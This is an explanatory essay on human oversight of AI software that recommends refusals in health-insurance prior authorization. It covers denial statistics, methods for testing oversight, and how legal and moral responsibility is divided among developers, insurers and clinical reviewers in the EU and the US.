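Some reversals may be tactical. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them, because an appeal it rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's quality rating would fall if the reviewer disagreed with the insurer. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing refusals. That rate fits a policy of conceding at least as well as it fits a mistake in almost every case. Such a policy would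 hardly justify the refusals, since an initial refusal delayed care by five to six days on average.

NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It refused 14% of them, while insurers that decided themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of NaviHealth's refusals that were appealed. HHS OIG asks whether contractors get enough training and oversight. The figures can't show whether software influenced these decisions. They also concern admissions, whereas the lawsuit is largely about when coverage ended.

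The skilled nursing report also found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, but 11% of those from everyone else. This gap deserves a group audit. It doesn't prove that more of the residents' refusals were wrong, because residents may qualify less often, but blind rereading of a sample from each group would show whether they were. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out the reasons for the gap and regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS didn't clearly agree or disagree. KFF expects CMS to require more detailed figures from 2027, though they won't be available for several years.

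A low number of appeals may be a bad sign. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will harm them. It recommends testing whether people can use the appeal process, whether a different person re-examines the case, and whether the same problem comes back.

### Checklists and experiments

An authority deciding whether an organisation complies with a legal duty of supervision, such as the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, could use any of these measures. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from checklists to experiments.

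A checklist turns the law into items that an auditor can tick. Their examples include whether the supervisor has been told about her tendency to trust AI output too much, whether she is adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly matches Article 14 to checks on whether operators can intervene, whether the organisation has documented its oversight, and whether the system keeps an audit trail. Checklists are cheap to use, and they would expose an insurer with no trained reviewers. But the invented plan could tick every box with a catch rate of zero. Adding more items doesn't solve the problem, because the list of skills, working conditions and time limits that might matter is open-ended.

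In an experiment, supervisors work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when they should and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two screens or two ways of organising the work. Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not hold for another office, and they may go out of date when the developer updates the software or the supervisors change. Langer and colleagues warn that such testing may take too many resources.

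The time these methods take can be estimated for the invented plan, again at 20 minutes a file. The estimate for the seeded test assumes 50 wrong and 50 right recommendations, which two specialists check beforehand. The experiment is the previous section's trial of a training course with 36 reviewers.

| Test (invented plan) | What it can establish | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Checklist | Someone has assigned the roles, held the training and installed the controls | About 2 days (assumed) |
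| Seeded test, 100 files | Roughly how many errors reviewers catch, and how often they overturn right refusals | 100 hours |
| Group audit, 400 files | Whether the software is wrong more often for one group | 133 hours |
| Experiment, 1,800 files | Whether a course or screen makes reviewers better | 600 hours |

These hours leave out design and analysis, which would add most to the experiment.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But an insurer whose reviewers sign everything may still tick every box, and that clear result wouldn't prompt an experiment. It would be safer to require a small seeded test from every organisation and to reserve experiments for developers or groups of insurers that can share the cost. A regulator could keep a bank of test files so that small insurers wouldn't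 have to build their own.

Someone would still have to set the pass mark. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. An insurer could prevent this by committing to a standard before the test, such as catching at least 60% of seeded errors in each group while overturning no more than 10% of correct refusals. The reviewers in the example would fail because they caught only 40% of the errors, although they overturned only 5% of correct refusals. Setting a standard for fairness is harder because its various definitions can't all be met at once. The regulator or the insurer would have to choose one before anyone saw the results.

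## Dividing responsibility between developer, organisation and reviewer

Even if a test shows that the invented health plan's reviewers miss 60% of the software's wrongful refusals, it can't settle who should be held responsible when patients go without care as a result. The developer, the plan and the reviewer each contributed to those refusals, and each can blame the other two.

### Three meanings of responsibility

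"Responsible" has at least three meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. A person can be responsible for a task, such as checking a file. A person can be accountable for a result, which means having to explain and justify it. A person or company can also be liable, and have to pay compensation or accept a punishment. In the invented plan, the reviewer has the task of checking refusals, the medical director might have to explain them to a regulator, and the plan might have to pay compensation.

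Software can be given a task, but most authors think it can't be accountable or liable. A language model can produce a justification for a refusal, but it has no duty to the patient. Penalties would have no effect on it because it has no money or licence to lose. If a health plan named its software as the accountable party, nobody would be accountable in practice.

This view is not quite settled, because a legislature could give an AI system a legal status like a company's, so that it could own money and be sued, and require an insurance fund for it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering such a status for the most advanced robots, but it had rejected the idea by 2020. People would still have to pay into the fund, so the legal status would mainly change which of them paid.

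The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst (2025) raises a different challenge in *Redefining intelligence*, arguing that a doctor and an algorithm can form a single "hybrid" decision-maker, in which it is very hard to tell who made a decision and why. This may accurately describe daily work, but a person can be responsible for part of a decision without being its sole author. Courts, for example, divide the cost of a collision between two drivers without having to name one of them as its sole cause.

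### When it is fair to blame a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out three conditions under which a supervisor is morally responsible for reducing a risk:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about the risk.
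- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted.

They add a fourth condition for effective supervision, which is that the reviewer has fitting intentions. A reviewer who has the time, evidence and authority to correct a refusal, but cares only about pleasing her manager, does not supervise effectively, though she is still responsible.

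The conditions are harder to apply than they look. Sterz and colleagues say that "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, give a person no causal power, whereas an unattractive option is still a real one. A reviewer who would lose her bonus for overriding the software therefore has causal power. Most people would still blame her less than a colleague who had nothing to lose, and would also blame the manager who designed the bonus.

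The knowledge condition has a similar difficulty. A reviewer who signs a refusal after 40 seconds doesn't know what the file contains, and it would be odd if her carelessness excused her. Moral philosophers usually look at the earlier choice that led to her ignorance. She is to blame for it if she had 20 minutes and used 40 seconds, but mostly not if the plan gave her only 40 seconds. The workload affects how fairly anyone can blame her, as well as how many errors she catches.

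She also can't be blamed for failing to see that the software treats group B worse, since no single file contains that information. The people who could have ordered a group audit are better candidates for blame. Sterz and colleagues allow for this, because several people can meet their conditions at once. They don't say how much power or knowledge is enough, and they warn against treating their account as a blueprint for the law.

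People who supervise a system seem to judge their own responsibility in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had a choice. A reviewer who feels her signature changes nothing may also try less hard, though this is an inference from the result.

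### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on people who don't meet these conditions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly manually with unreliable speed readings. She argues that people may misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system.

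Her term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, a professional community of ethnographers. This can happen by accident or by design. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger in badly designed supervision, which can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

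A few famous accidents can't show how often blame falls on the nearest person, and that person has sometimes made a serious mistake. But refusals of care fit the pattern well. In California, for example, insurers must name the professional responsible for a refusal, so the treating doctor learns the reviewer's name but probably never the developer's.

### How responsibility falls in hospitals

Van Voorst's fieldwork shows two very different ways for a clinician to be "in the loop". In a Dutch hospital, she sat with a dermatologist who used software that estimates the risk of skin cancer from photographs of moles. He knew that the software rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. When it gave an extremely high score, he told her, "that is when my work truly begins". After one alarming result, he zoomed in on the photograph, decided something was off and wanted to see the patient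 before doing anything else.

In an Estonian laboratory, an AI system searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The physicians said that AI should never work autonomously, and described their own role as human supervision. But none understood how the system reached its results, and no human could have repeated its work. The head of the department laughed at the suggestion that the system might make mistakes. Another member of staff said she had "no idea what this AI exactly does" when van Voorst asked her whether someone should act as the human overseer.

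The clinicians also seemed unaware of who had shaped the system. Its programmer had built it during a PhD funded by a pharmaceutical company, which wanted to detect diseases that it had treatments for or was developing treatments for. The company's choice of diseases determined what the system looked for, but the formal supervisors couldn't have identified that choice from the results on their screens.

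By Sterz and colleagues' standard, the dermatologist could fairly be held responsible for how he responded to an alarm, but the laboratory's physicians knew too little to be held responsible for the system's errors. Van Voorst admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the laboratory staff rarely saw patients. She doesn't claim that their system was wrong, and she could attend only one short meeting where they discussed its results. Even so, she sensibly concludes that the rules shouldn't name clinicians as supervisors of a system they can't understand or check, and that someone has to decide who should supervise it instead.

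Clinicians elsewhere share this concern. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Van Voorst, 2024) draws on discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers. Van Voorst warns that responsibility could shift from the people who design and buy the technology to the people who use it. Training doesn't necessarily prepare users for that responsibility. A Dutch professor of cardiology told her that staff attended courses in large numbers to meet a requirement, while thinking about their next patient.

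### The duty of independent judgment

There is still a good case for holding the reviewer responsible. She holds a professional licence, and the plan needs her signature because the public trusts people with that licence to think for themselves. If she could excuse a wrongful refusal by blaming the software, she would have less reason to read the file. She also has some power, because the plan can't lawfully issue many of its refusals unless she or a colleague signs them.

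Many people in healthcare think professionals should oversee the use of AI. Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, an interview study, considered it essential that professionals validate AI-assisted diagnoses. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a review, concludes that clinicians should decide when and how to use an AI system's output. These views about what professionals should do don't show that they can do it.

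One of van Voorst's participants, a professor of ethical AI, argued that doctors should not be expected to understand an algorithm or answer for its mistakes, since nobody expects this of a weatherman. The comparison works for the Estonian laboratory but less well for prior authorization, where a reviewer has the patient's records and the training to judge them without knowing anything about algorithms.

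It therefore helps to separate the duty to judge a case from the duty to vouch for the software. A reviewer can reasonably owe the patient an independent judgment of the medical file if she has the time and authority to make one, but she can't reasonably guarantee that the software is accurate or fair, because that requires data and skills she doesn't have. An employment contract that made her responsible for "validating the AI" would confuse the two duties, to her disadvantage.

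### One wrongful refusal, three divisions

Suppose the invented plan's software estimates people's need for care from what insurers have spent on them in the past. A man in group B has had a hip operation, and his surgeon requests nursing at home. He meets the plan's criteria because he can't dress or climb stairs alone, which his surgeon noted near the end of a long file. But insurers have spent little on him, so the software rates his need as low and recommends a refusal. The plan has four reviewers for work that needs nine. One of them reads the file for nine minutes and signs the refusal without reaching the surgeon's note. The man falls on his stairs, and his injuries cost him $40,000.

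All three parties could have prevented this. The developer could have chosen a better stand-in for need, the plan could have hired more reviewers, and the reviewer could have looked for the surgeon's notes first.

**The reviewer answers for each decision.** This division is simple, the patient knows whom to blame, and the reviewer has a strong reason to be careful. But if the team catches 40% of the plan's 600 monthly errors, each reviewer signs about 90 wrongful refusals a month. If one in a hundred led to a claim like this man's, she would owe an average of $36,000 a month. She would probably resign or approve almost everything. The software would keep making the same mistake, because the people who could change it would owe nothing.

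**The organisation answers for the whole process.** Under this division, the man could claim from the plan without proving whether the software, the workload or the reviewer was at fault. The plan chose the software, could have tested it on group B and decides how long reviewers have, so the party that can see most of the process would pay. Green's proposal that agencies justify their supervision of an algorithm before they use it also makes the organisation responsible.

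But liability alone may not change the workload. At the same rate of claims, the plan would pay $144,000 a month for its 360 uncorrected errors. Suppose five more reviewers would raise the catch rate to 60% and cost $12,000 each. The plan would spend $60,000 to avoid $48,000 in claims, and would also have to pay for the extra treatments. If few patients claim, compensating them is cheaper than preventing the refusals.

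**The parties share liability according to their control over the error.** This seems the fairest of the three divisions, and the only one that makes the developer directly liable. The table shows one way to estimate each party's control over group B's wrongful refusals. It assumes that the poor stand-in causes 150 of the software's 270 errors in group B, and that one careful reviewer could raise her own catch rate from 40% to 50% in the time she has.

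| Change (invented plan, group B, one month) | Who controls it | Wrongful refusals left | Prevented |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 162 | 0 |
| A better stand-in for need | Developer | 72 | 90 |
| 20 minutes for each file | Plan | 108 | 54 |
| More care by one reviewer in the time she has | Reviewer | 155 | 7 |

On these figures, the developer and the plan have most of the control. But the first two changes together would prevent 114 wrongful refusals, not the 144 that adding their separate effects would suggest, because some errors would disappear with either change. Any one of the three changes might have prevented the man's fall, so each party can truthfully say that the others might have prevented it. A patient who had to prove everyone's share would need several experts and a good deal of money.

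A combination would avoid much of this. The plan could compensate the patient in full and then recover part of the money from the developer, in a dispute between two companies that can afford lawyers. The reviewer would face retraining or discipline only for carelessness within her control. However, the developer may insist on a clause in the software contract that makes the plan bear all the losses. A large insurer can refuse such a clause more easily than a small clinic.

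The organisation also has to assign the tasks that come before any claim. *eHealth implementation in Europe*, a review of digital health in general, found that technology can make health workers feel responsible all the time. One remedy it lists is sending warnings to the organisation rather than to individuals. In the invented plan, a warning about group B's error rate should go to the monitor and to a named manager who can suspend the software. Sending it to four reviewers instead could make them feel guilty about a problem they have no means of fixing.

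### Liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes close to the combined approach for some injuries. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people for the harm it causes, even if they can't prove negligence.

Several of its rules would help the man with the hip operation:

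- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the developer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, as long as the patient shows that this is likely.
- The developer's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm.

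The last rule works against the moral crumple zone because a developer couldn't reduce what it owed the man by pointing out that a reviewer had signed the refusal. It could still try to recover money from the plan afterwards.

The directive still has large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. If the man had paid for a nurse himself and never fallen, his loss would have been purely financial and the directive would not have covered it. Its preamble says that discrimination alone does not trigger liability, so group B's higher error rate would not give anyone a claim. A developer might also argue that software for coverage decisions is not unsafe in the directive's sense, and no court has yet ruled on that. Software already on the market remains under the 1985 directive, and whether that directive treats software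 as a product is disputed.

The directive also does not cover the workload, since a shortage of reviewers is not a defect in a product. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue organisations that use AI carelessly by letting courts presume, in certain cases, a causal link between an organisation's fault and the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A claim against the plan therefore depends on national law, under which an employer often has to pay for its employees' negligence but the patient usually has to prove fault.

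### Malpractice and medical boards in the United States

American malpractice law has no general rule for AI. A patient must show that a doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and harmed them as a result. The duty is difficult to prove against an insurer's reviewer, who has never met the patient, and states differ on whether the reviewer owes one.

*Wickline v. State of California*, decided in 1986, still illustrates the problem. Lois Wickline's surgeon asked the state's Medicaid programme for eight more days in hospital, and it approved four. She went home and later lost her leg. The court did not hold the state liable, because her doctors had discharged her without protest and could not use the payer as a scapegoat. But it added that payers can be liable when defects in the design or operation of their cost controls lead to bad medical decisions. A poor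 measure of need and an impossible workload for reviewers would both seem to be defects of this kind.

Many patients can't use this argument. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, blocks state-law claims of this kind against insurers that refuse coverage under employers' plans. These patients can generally recover the value of the treatment but not compensation for the injury. If the man was insured through an employer, he could claim the price of the nurse but not the $40,000.

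A reviewer can also face discipline from the state board that licenses her. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the board could investigate an insurer's medical director for refusing to authorise a gallbladder operation, because he had made a medical decision. Under 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, the physician who chooses to use AI bears the responsibility. She should apply her own judgment to its output and be able to give reasons for her decision. This guidance fits a doctor who chooses her own tools better than a reviewer whose employer chose them. It is not binding until a board adopts it, and the boards have no power over developers.

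Licensing law therefore comes close to the first of the three divisions, in which the reviewer is accountable for each decision. This is because a board can take away a doctor's licence but can't order an insurer to hire more doctors.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

In an American trial, a jury may have to decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. To study how jurors might do this, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

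When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if he had followed the advice. A doctor who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave standard care instead did not receive similar leniency. Participants seemed to care both about whether the treatment was standard and about whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger penalty for disagreement in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Their verdicts depended on whether the AI had missed it too:

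| Participants who sided with the patient | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which suggests that lawyers should explain a system's error rate to the jury. In both experiments, participants read short written cases and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the verdict, so the percentages are a poor guide to actual trials.

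For doctors who treat patients, such verdicts could encourage automation bias, because disagreeing with the software becomes legally riskier than agreeing. But if an insurer's reviewer overrides a recommendation to refuse treatment, the patient gets the treatment and has little reason to sue. He is most likely to sue when she agreed with the software and refused. If jurors treat her agreement with the AI as a sign of care, she will find it easier to defend the decisions that supervision is supposed to prevent. Nobody appears to have tested this with an insurer's reviewer, and jurors might have less sympathy for her than for a radiologist.

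### The American rule on discriminatory tools

One US federal rule makes the organisation responsible for biased software. Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The section is part of a 2024 rule that the US health department (HHS) issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, HHS counts utilization management and eligibility tools among these tools, so the rule should cover prior authorization software.

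Since May 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* has also placed two continuing duties on organisations. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. HHS doesn't prescribe particular steps.

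Section 92.210 was still in force in the summer of 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include section 92.210. In July 2026 the section's compliance dates still appeared in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), part of a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the regulations.

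Under this rule, if HHS finds that an organisation has discriminated, it can require remedies for former members and for people who would have taken part in a programme if the discrimination hadn't happened. That could include patients whom a risk score had excluded from a care programme without their knowledge.

But the rule may not cover the error that harmed the man with the hip operation. Past spending doesn't measure race or any of the other listed characteristics, so the plan might have no duty to identify its software as a risk. The well-known algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients also left out race. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias. The plan would still be subject to the general ban on discrimination, but someone would have to show that an unintended effect counts as discrimination.

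That has become harder for race. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. Under that doctrine, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. MAHA Daily Brief's *Daily Brief 7/24/26* (2026) quotes the department's civil rights director, Paula Stannard, as saying that HHS would not pressure doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

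The change concerns the Title VI regulations and doesn't alter the text of section 92.210. But Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so HHS may now read both in the same way. If it does, the department would be unlikely to act against an organisation that used a biased stand-in without meaning to discriminate. Deliberately choosing such a stand-in would still be unlawful, and the change doesn't directly affect protection against discrimination by sex, age or disability.

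An organisation also needs information from the developer to find out whether a tool uses a poor stand-in for what it is meant to measure. Since 2025, American rules have required developers of certified health record software to supply a "model card" for their AI tools, with details of the training data and maintenance. HHS proposed abolishing this requirement in December 2025, and Fenwick, a law firm, reported that the department expected to finish the change in August 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, officials saw no public evidence that the cards had improved patient care. Without the cards, a hospital would have to obtain the same details through its contract with the developer, or test the software on its own patients.
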